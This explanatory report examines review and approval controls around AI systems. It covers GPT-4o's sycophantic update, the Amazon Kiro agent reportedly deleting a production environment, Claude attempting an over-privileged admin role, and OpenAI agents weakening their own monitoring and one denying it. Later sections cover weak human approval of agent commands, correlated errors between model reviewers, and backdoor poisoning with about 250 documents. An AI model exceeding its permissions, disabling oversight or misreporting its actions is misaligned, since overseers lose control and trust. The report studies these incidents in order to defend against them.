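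None of the tests used to decide whether to launch the update measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

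The A/B results deserved little weight on this question because they measured much the same user approval that had helped push the model towards agreeable answers in training. The training process and the test therefore had an error in common, as the three employees at Citibank did.

A rough calculation with made-up rates shows why the good A/B results should have given little reassurance. Suppose 10% of updates are too sycophantic, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 20% of the rest. When testers are uneasy, the chance that the update is too sycophantic is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. Now suppose A/B tests go well for 80% of ordinary updates but 90% of sycophantic ones, because people enjoy agreement. A good result then raises the chance slightly, to 27%. Good A/B results can't lower the chance as long as sycophantic updates are at least as likely as ordinary ones to get them.

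In the same example, three-quarters of the updates that made testers uneasy would have been fine, so letting every hunch stop a launch would cause many needless delays. That partly excuses OpenAI's decision makers. A sensible compromise is to postpone the launch briefly, ask the testers what bothers them and write a test for it. OpenAI already had researchers who could have helped with that.

After the launch, OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. People are tempted to skip review of prompt changes because they are quick to make, but here that speed let OpenAI respond before the old version was restored.

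In its May 2 postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter explanation, had included more about changes to the training and the system prompt.

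These promises came four days after the rollback began, so they are not evidence that the new process works. In the postmortem, OpenAI doesn't say who can insist on blocking a launch or who can overrule that person. The best evidence would be a record of every update that testers questioned and what OpenAI did next. The absence of another sycophancy scandal would be weaker evidence, because the new automated tests could prevent one even if the testers had no more influence than before.

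### Who noticed and how fast

| Change | How review failed | Who noticed | Time to correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee skipped confirmation | X users reading the prompt | Immediate once users complained |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone circumvented it | Users reading the replies | Several hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Promised checks covered prompt edits, not the code that supplied other instructions | Users and xAI, from the replies | About 16 hours |
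| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts | Some testers before launch, then users and OpenAI | About 3 days to the first fix, 5 to the full rollback |

A hard block on unreviewed prompt changes would have stopped the February change, and the May change too if nobody could switch the block off. It would probably have missed the July instructions, because they came from elsewhere in the software. For GPT-4o, more reviewers might not have helped, because OpenAI could have overruled them too.

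The sycophantic update also lasted longest because it was the hardest to recognize. A remark about South Africa in answer to an unrelated question is obviously wrong, but a single flattering reply seems polite. Sycophancy becomes clear only across many conversations, so a company needs to measure it before launch.

An obvious fault can persist too if it reaches few people. In August 2026, some Grok users began receiving gibberish on a Wednesday morning. The next morning, Grok's account on X was still posting that the official status page showed every service fully operational, according to Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed the replies to a technical glitch. Nothing suggests that anyone had evaded a review, and TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault. But a status page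 that tracks only whether the service is running will not detect nonsensical replies.

### When the boss orders the change

Two-person approval works only if the second person can say no. If the head of the company wants a change, a reviewer who refuses may lose her job, so her approval adds little protection. Swain and Guttmann would have called this high or complete dependence.

There is little evidence about Musk's part in the 2025 changes. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved in the February change, and xAI did not say who was responsible for the one in May. On July 4 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly", and he said he later worked on the system prompt himself. None of this shows that he ordered a harmful change, but a reviewer will find it hard to treat the owner's edits like anyone else's.

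In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over Grok's sexual images. Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to build Grok's appeal on sexual content, and that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Both states cite an estimate by the campaign group CCDH that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images on X in eight days from late December 2025, including about 23,000 of children. On December 1, 2026, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with his companies (Willis (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). It alleges that they ignored years of warnings, including some from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). Musk has said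 that Grok can no longer make such images, but Oregon and Virginia dispute this. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

If Virginia is right, a better review process would not have prevented the harm, because the company's leaders wanted the safeguards gone. An executive who openly accepts a risk is using authority the company gave him, not evading separation of duties. Only people he does not control, such as directors, regulators or courts, can stop him.

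A company can at least make such decisions visible. It can require the executive to record his name and reasons, keep the record where he can't edit it, and send a copy to the board. The researcher Renée DiResta included audit trails among the remedies she proposed after the May incident. Public prompts are more useful against an executive than against a rogue employee, since outside readers don't work for him. But he may also decide what the company publishes, which is another reason to make publication automatic. OpenAI's postmortem says "we decided" to launch and does not identify who overruled the testers.

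Reviewers also need protection from managers below the chief executive. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued, claiming the company had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*, he blames co-founder Jimmy Ba, not Musk, and claims Ba ignored Musk's direction to follow the law. The claims were untested when the suit became public. If they are true, an engineer who can't reach anyone above the manager he is accusing can lose his job for objecting, even when the chief executive has told that manager to follow the law.

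## The Amazon Kiro outage and approval of AI agents' actions

People made the changes that went wrong at xAI and OpenAI, but an AI agent reportedly made the one that caused a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands on a company's servers. The agent was Kiro, AWS's own coding tool, and the outage affected a service that customers use to track their cloud spending.

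### Two accounts of one outage

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes that report, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator, so Kiro had the engineer's permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineer did not need it.

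Amazon blamed user error in the form of a misconfigured role (the set of permissions an account holds), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the event "extremely limited" because it affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customers had asked about it. The region was one of AWS's two in mainland China. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

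The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it later made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. Both sides therefore describe an engineer who had too much access and didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon is right that the same role would have let a person delete the environment. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose the deletion, and the rules gave nobody except its operator a chance to object.

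Amazon also pointed out that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before every action. The engineer who gave Kiro the task answers these requests, so this isn't two-person approval. Amazon has not said whether the engineer had switched the requests off or approved the deletion.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving the AI tool Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and its public statement called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident was confined to a system outside AWS.

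### The retail site in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in the worst one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. Only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months. Fortune (2026) relayed the newspaper's report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

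Amazon denied most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. CNBC, which obtained internal documents, reported that Treadwell had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The phrase could mean extra approvals or something else, so it's unclear whether Amazon adopted the sign-off rule.

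Even if Amazon's version is correct, it shows a weakness in the reported rule requiring sign-off for AI-assisted changes. If an engineer takes bad advice from an AI tool and types the command himself, the change is AI-assisted but the records show an ordinary one, so the rule relies on engineers to declare the assistance. A rule based on how much damage a change could do would apply whether or not an AI tool suggested it.

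### When an agent borrows an engineer's account

When an agent runs under an engineer's account, the two share one identity. The engineer sets the task, and the agent works out the commands and runs them, but the log attributes everything to the engineer. If the account can also approve changes, the agent may be able to approve its own. Investigators say an employee at Punjab National Bank acted as two people by using a colleague's password, whereas coding agents often share an engineer's identity as part of their normal setup.

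Inherited access also makes role drift more dangerous, because the agent receives every permission the engineer has accumulated, including unused ones. Agents can try to use more access than a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check blocked the attempt.

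The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own account, with only the permissions its task requires. A forum post, *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, argues that this probably won't be enough at AI companies, because agents doing engineers' work will need the wide access of insiders while being as numerous as outside users. Companies normally guard against insiders with code review and multi-party approval, which both depend on human labor. One commenter replied that a company could probably get 80% of the benefit with 20% of the access. That is a guess, but the commenter seems closer to the truth about a job like Kiro's, since work on a cost-tracking service should rarely require permission to delete its whole environment.

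Existing rules may not cover AI agents. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that most US government policies on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", although AI models now have authorized access to classified networks.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding tasks had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent later denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026; Reuters, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). An agent's user account should therefore have no control over the systems that monitor it.

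### How people answer permission requests

Asking the engineer to approve each action is a weak control even when the engineer is honest and competent. Anthropic has published the most data on this, from its coding agent Claude Code. Until recently, Claude Code asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

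Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users increasingly let Claude Code run without any manual approval as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users did so in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic interprets the trend as a gradual build-up of trust, but cautions that part of it may come from users changing the default setting, which requires approval for every action.

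By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Users who choose these settings approve actions before anyone has seen them. The settings can also stay in place after the reason for them has passed, as happened with the permission that Ronin's attackers used.

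A 97% acceptance rate could still be appropriate if nearly all the requests are harmless, as with doctors who override drug warnings, so Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous one. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

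The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing at stake, so engineers protecting a real system may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an automated check the default. But the drop from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from alert fatigue, and an engineer supervising an agent all day can easily see more than 50 requests.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans before answering. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for a different design, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users catch.

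### Handing approval to another model

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. A separate model examines the riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, which limits how often an agent can try again.

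In the experiment with paid testers, this check blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a tired human adds very little to a good automated check.

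The check does less well on ambiguous cases. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. That version also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by Anthropic's staff.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorize overwriting the project's history. This error resembles misplaced trust among human checkers. Anthropic had anticipated part of the problem and hid the agent's explanations from the reviewing model, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions,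 the check performed worse. At Citibank, by contrast, the maker told the checker what to expect before he looked.

Anthropic does not present the check as a replacement for careful human review, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### Mistakes that models have in common

A company can also use AI to review the code its agents write, but if the author and reviewer are both language models, they may make the same mistakes.

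*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but author and reviewer may share a larger proportion of them.

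Asking many models may not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

Some pairs of models are more independent than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models write by measuring how well their answers to open-ended prompts compress together. They compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 means no more shared error than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore remove about half of the excess shared error, though they did not test whether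 such pairs make better reviewers.

A program can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defense program, and their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. This time AI agents wrote the programs, and 48 passed an initial screening. In tests on a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131.

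In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting gave less than 30% of the possible gain.

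These experiments compare authors with one another, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewers. A model may recognize a mistake in finished code that it would have made when writing the code itself.

### When author and reviewer are the same model

Models can find many of their own mistakes when asked to. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a theorem prover had shown to be insecure, and flagged 70 of them. But because all 89 were insecure, a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

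*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated actions as safer and more correct when they attributed the actions to themselves. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed instructions planted by an attacker. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that a fresh session without the original conversation brought only a small and statistically insignificant improvement. A different model may help more, depending on the model. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models, since superseded, write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review them. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

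| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of its own work repaired three programs and broke three others. GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so self-review can help. The worst combination was a weaker reviewer with the power to rewrite a stronger author's code. A reviewer who could only reject a change would do less damage, because a mistaken rejection causes delay but leaves the code intact.

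Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than from its being a different model. Song also could not verify most of the records of the same-model reviews.

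Two copies of one model are highly dependent, in the sense that Swain and Guttmann used for human checkers. If the model misunderstands what a command will delete, the copy that writes the command and the copy that reviews it will probably share the misunderstanding. A harmful tendency learned in training is a more serious problem, because both copies would have it and one could approve what the other did without any collusion between them.

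### The case for a reviewer that reads everything

AI reviewers don't get tired, and they are cheap enough to read every change, two advantages that are not reflected in these results. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check's detection rate stayed flat as sessions got longer.

People are already falling behind on reviewing AI-assisted code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per change rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. TechTarget describes a survey of 1,100 developers by a company that sells a code-scanning tool. Only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96% did not trust it to be correct. Many changes would therefore probably go unreviewed if an AI did not review them.

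Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 code changes to review, all written by AI agents for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The strongest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong changes on its low-effort setting and 45% on high. The three models rejected about 9% of the correct changes across all settings. Opus reviews cost about nine cents each on average, or around $860 per 10,000.

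Catching 55% of the errors that tests missed is good value at that price. The reviewers may deserve a little more credit, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. But Shen and colleagues, who include developers of an AI review tool, concluded that no setting was a strong gate. AI systems both wrote and reviewed the changes. A reviewer that lets through nearly half of the wrong changes should not be the only approver for anything hard to undo.

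AI reviewers could instead examine everything and leave people with a few decisions that matter. Fewer requests will not be enough, because Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Someone other than the engineer who set the task should approve an action like deleting a live environment. The approver also needs better evidence than the agent's description, such as a list from a system the agent cannot alter, showing what the command will delete and which customers depend on it.

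## Tampering with training runs and training data

Sabotage of a training run can look like bad luck, whereas the Kiro outage was hard to miss because it stopped a service that customers used. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern it accused of interfering with AI model training. His former colleagues say they had by then spent months looking for faults in their hardware, data and code.

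### The intern at ByteDance

That October, ByteDance responded publicly to WeChat messages claiming that an intern's code had affected more than 8,000 GPUs (the processors that train models) and cost tens of millions of dollars. Wu (2024), in *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*, reports that the company called these claims exaggerated and said no commercial project had suffered. The figure of up to $10 million in Fortune (2024) also came from social media posts. ByteDance sought much less when it sued in November, asking for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

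The intern was Tian Keyu, who has since founded an AI company. He told his side on a podcast in October 2026, and within a day former colleagues published a long reply. ByteDance's version in the table comes from an internal notice described in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site iFeng. The other two versions come mainly from the same outlet's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

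| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in roughly ten days | March to July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack a research team's training runs | Stopped or froze one intern's programs | Altered shared model files and training software, disrupting at least two projects |
| Why | Unhappy with how the team allocated resources | Retaliation against an intern who stopped other people's programs | Not the main subject of their reply |

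None of these parties is neutral. The colleagues offer the most detail, including code and login records. Some signed their names, and 凤凰网科技 counted three named witnesses and confirmed that they had worked at ByteDance. That supports the document's authenticity but not every claim in it. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) stresses that the allegations come from one side. Still, Tian's figure of ten days is hard to reconcile even with the company's shorter timeline.

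The trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that Bloomberg saw a ruling that also took away his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it is unclear whether the lost wages are on top of that sum.

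### What his access allowed

Tian had been in the group for three years, longer than any other intern, and interns led many of its projects, according to 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026). Sources disagree about how he gained access. Wu relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that he exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. His former colleagues allege that his scripts used administrator rights to replace files in PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. In both versions, he could change shared files without anyone else's approval. It is not public whether he had accumulated administrator rights over three years, which would be role drift, or whether the team gave them to everyone.

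The colleagues say the trouble began with LlamaGen, an image-generation project. Its training kept failing until a developer downloaded a fresh copy of T5, a published language model that the project used. The team later found that someone had altered the copy in its shared folder. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider altered weights relatively easy to detect because developers can compare them with saved versions. This works only if someone makes the comparison. If the colleagues are right, comparing the shared file's hash with that of a fresh download would have revealed the alteration in minutes.

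The same check would have worked on PyTorch. The scripts allegedly restored each altered file's timestamp and permissions so that it looked untouched, but a hash comparison would still have exposed the change. A program could have compared the training software with the official release every night and reported any changes the team had not made deliberately.

A team member investigating a failed run on July 30 happened to notice strange changes in the code that feeds data to the model. The machine's login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used it. The next day the team found suspicious code in Tian's personal folder. The team was lucky that the login records were intact, since an employee with administrator rights can often edit them.

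The colleagues also say Tian took part in the meetings where they tried to find the fault. Kerviel had similarly been the one who explained his own anomalies. A team investigating repeated failures could ask someone outside the project to examine the logs before the team discusses possible causes, since someone in that discussion may have caused the failures.

Chinese media call the case "model poisoning", and Tian objects to the term. He is right that this was not data poisoning in the research sense, because the accusations concern software and weights, not training examples. The distinction does little to help his defense, but it affects which controls would have been useful. Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks on training software plausible but exclude them from the scope of their report.

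### An account that still worked

According to 杨's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026), Tian says he lost his access soon after he was discovered. Another company, in Beijing, announced that access had ended but did not enforce the change. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes an engineer surnamed Wang, whose department made short AI-generated dramas. The company moved the department's files to a new group of servers and told staff they could no longer use the old one. Everyone, including Wang, replied that they had received the message.

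On September 3, 2024, Wang logged in to the old servers with his existing password. He could not find his own department's folder, so he opened one that belonged to the AI game department, entered a command to delete everything in it, and went home. Operations staff stopped the command more than 17 hours later. By then it had affected about 89 terabytes in the folder, which had held the game department's models and their training data. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal in June 2026.

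The company had treated an announcement as if it were a hard block. As with the forgotten permission at Ronin, closing the accounts on the day of the move would have been enough. A limit on bulk deletion would also have helped. If the command worked at a steady pace, it reached another terabyte about every 11 minutes, so a system that paused after the first terabyte and required a second person's approval to continue would have saved nearly everything. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to authorize changes to datasets and keeping copies in separate locations.

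### Reading a dataset

In both Chinese cases, comparing the files with a clean copy would have shown what had changed. A new dataset often has no clean copy, so someone has to decide whether its contents are acceptable.

A reviewer can read a small code change in full and run the program before approving it. With a dataset of 100 million documents, she can only read a sample, and she can't see the data's effect until someone has trained a model on it. Even then, that effect is mixed with the effects of everything else in training, as it was in OpenAI's sycophantic update.

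A harmful addition can also be tiny. Souly and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. Larger models did not need many more bad documents. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the documents averaged 1,150 tokens, or word fragments, for a total of about 290,000. If each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the bad documents would be 0.0024% of the smallest model's data but only 0.00011% of the largest model's. A developer therefore can't rely on a growing dataset to dilute their effect.

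Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, which goes beyond what Souly and colleagues tested. Banerjee and Aarne's example is a model with 5 trillion parameters, almost 400 times larger than the largest in the experiment. Another study they cite gives the extrapolation some support. It tested 24 models, and the larger ones learned harmful behavior from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones did. Souly and colleagues also made sure that the bad documents reached the model, whereas an outsider who posts them online can't know whether the developer will collect them or filter them out. And reacting to a trigger is a much simpler behavior than pursuing an attacker's goals in every situation, which Banerjee and Aarne say poisoned web data may or may not be able to produce.

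If 250 of 100 million documents are bad, or 1 in 400,000, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer must read about 1.2 million documents, because 1 − (1 − 1/400,000)^1,200,000 is roughly 0.95. At one minute each, that would take 20,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten people.

These figures also assume that the reviewer recognizes every bad document she reads. If she recognizes only one in ten, she needs to read about 12 million documents. A second signature adds little when both reviewers have read only a sample of 10,000.

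Automatic filters can improve these odds. Suppose a filter flags 90% of the bad documents and 0.1% of the good ones. It would flag about 100,000 documents, 225 of them bad. A reviewer who reads 1,300 of the flagged documents has a 95% chance of reading at least one bad one. Reviewers can therefore use a filter to choose what to read even if it is too crude to delete documents automatically.

Filtering out all the poison is much harder. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of bad documents, an attacker needs a thousand times as many, or 250,000 in this case. In their example, that would still be only 0.00029% of the training data. I think they slightly underrate the filter, since an outsider who publishes 250,000 poisoned documents is more likely to be noticed than one who publishes 250. But the calculation also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every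 bad document, and an attacker who knows how the filter works can write documents that it will miss.

### When the examples look harmless

Banerjee and Aarne summarize some research on poisoned data that a careful reader would approve. In one study, a language model failed to remove the bad examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behavior it was meant to cause. In another, a model learned a backdoor by generalizing from examples that seemed to be about something else, although neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior appeared in its training data.

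A third line of research concerns data that one model writes to train another. The second model can pick up a trait of the first from text that seems unrelated to that trait. This works only when both models derive from the same original model, but companies increasingly train models on text from their own earlier models. A developer therefore needs to know which model wrote each example, and can't learn this by reading the example.

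Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting any of these three kinds of data. If they are right, a reviewer's chance of recognizing a bad example is close to zero, and checking a larger sample doesn't help. The checks have to rest on where the data came from, who could change it, and how the finished model behaves. The experiments show that such poisoning is possible, but not that anyone has used it against a deployed model. The real incident that Banerjee and Aarne cite was cruder. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and it ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass the model's safety rules.

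### Less data, fewer checks

An attacker usually needs inside access to poison post-training data, because most of it comes from private sources. Banerjee and Aarne judge it "likely" that this data gets less rigorous vetting than the web text used in pretraining. They reason that companies know outsiders try to poison public web pages but may underestimate the risk from their own employees. They base this on judgment rather than measurement, and practices probably differ between companies.

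If they are right, companies are neglecting post-training data, which is the easiest to check because the datasets are usually much smaller than pretraining datasets. With 250 bad examples among 100,000, a reviewer would need to read only about 1,200 at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a thousandth of the number needed if the 250 were among 100 million documents. One person could read 1,200 examples in a few days, though this would not catch bad examples that look harmless. An insider may also need fewer than 250, since he can study the filters and choose examples that will pass them.

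Outsiders can also tamper with some post-training data. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a company trains on its users' ratings, people can provoke bad answers and then give them a thumbs-up. OpenAI's sycophantic update showed that such ratings can distort a model even when nobody intends harm.

### Honest mistakes in the reward code

Accidental errors in training are easier to find than deliberate poisoning, provided someone looks in the right place. One such error is accidentally giving the program that scores a model's answers access to the reasoning the model writes before answering. Developers may read that reasoning for signs of misconduct. If the score depends on it, training can teach the model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing.

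Suppose an engineer changes the format of the training records, and the scoring program now receives the reasoning along with the answer in 5% of them. A reviewer could read every line of the scoring program and approve it, because the mistake is in its input. The program would still run without crashing and produce plausible scores.

Reading 59 random records from the scoring program's actual inputs gives a 95% chance of finding the error. An engineer can automate this check by putting a distinctive word in the reasoning of a few test records, then searching for it in those inputs. The comparison with 1.2 million documents is a little unfair, since an accident could also affect one record in 400,000. But a formatting mistake tends to affect every record of a certain type, while a saboteur has a reason to keep his changes rare.

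The check works only if the company keeps the inputs. A log of the final scores would not reveal the mistake.

### Who selects, filters, trains and evaluates

A company can prevent any one person from controlling everything that happens to a dataset, even if nobody can read all of it.

| Job | What one person could do alone | How someone else can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Select the data | Add harmful examples | Run filters written by another team |
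| Write the filters | Leave a gap for particular examples | Plant known bad examples and see whether the filters catch them |
| Start the training run | Use data or software that nobody approved | Compare file hashes with the approval record |
| Evaluate the model | Ignore or hide bad results | Repeat the tests on a copy taken directly from storage |

The person who writes the filters should not know which examples a colleague has planted, or he could write filters that catch those and let others through. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest giving different stages of filtering to different teams, so that no one insider understands the whole process. They admit that this slows people down, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few who understand all of it. For most developers, I would start with the hash comparison when a run begins, because it needs no judgment and would stop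 someone from swapping the data after approval.

Evaluators need to know that they are testing the right model. Tian's former colleagues also allege that the image model he put online for the team to try was PixArt, a publicly available model, not the one the team was training. They say he added the word "City" to every request so that anyone who tried the same request in PixArt would get different pictures. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded when 凤凰网科技 reported this, and it remains one side's allegation. Any team that tests a model through a page run by its developer is exposed to this kind of substitution, which an evaluator can avoid by loading the weights from storage and checking their hash.

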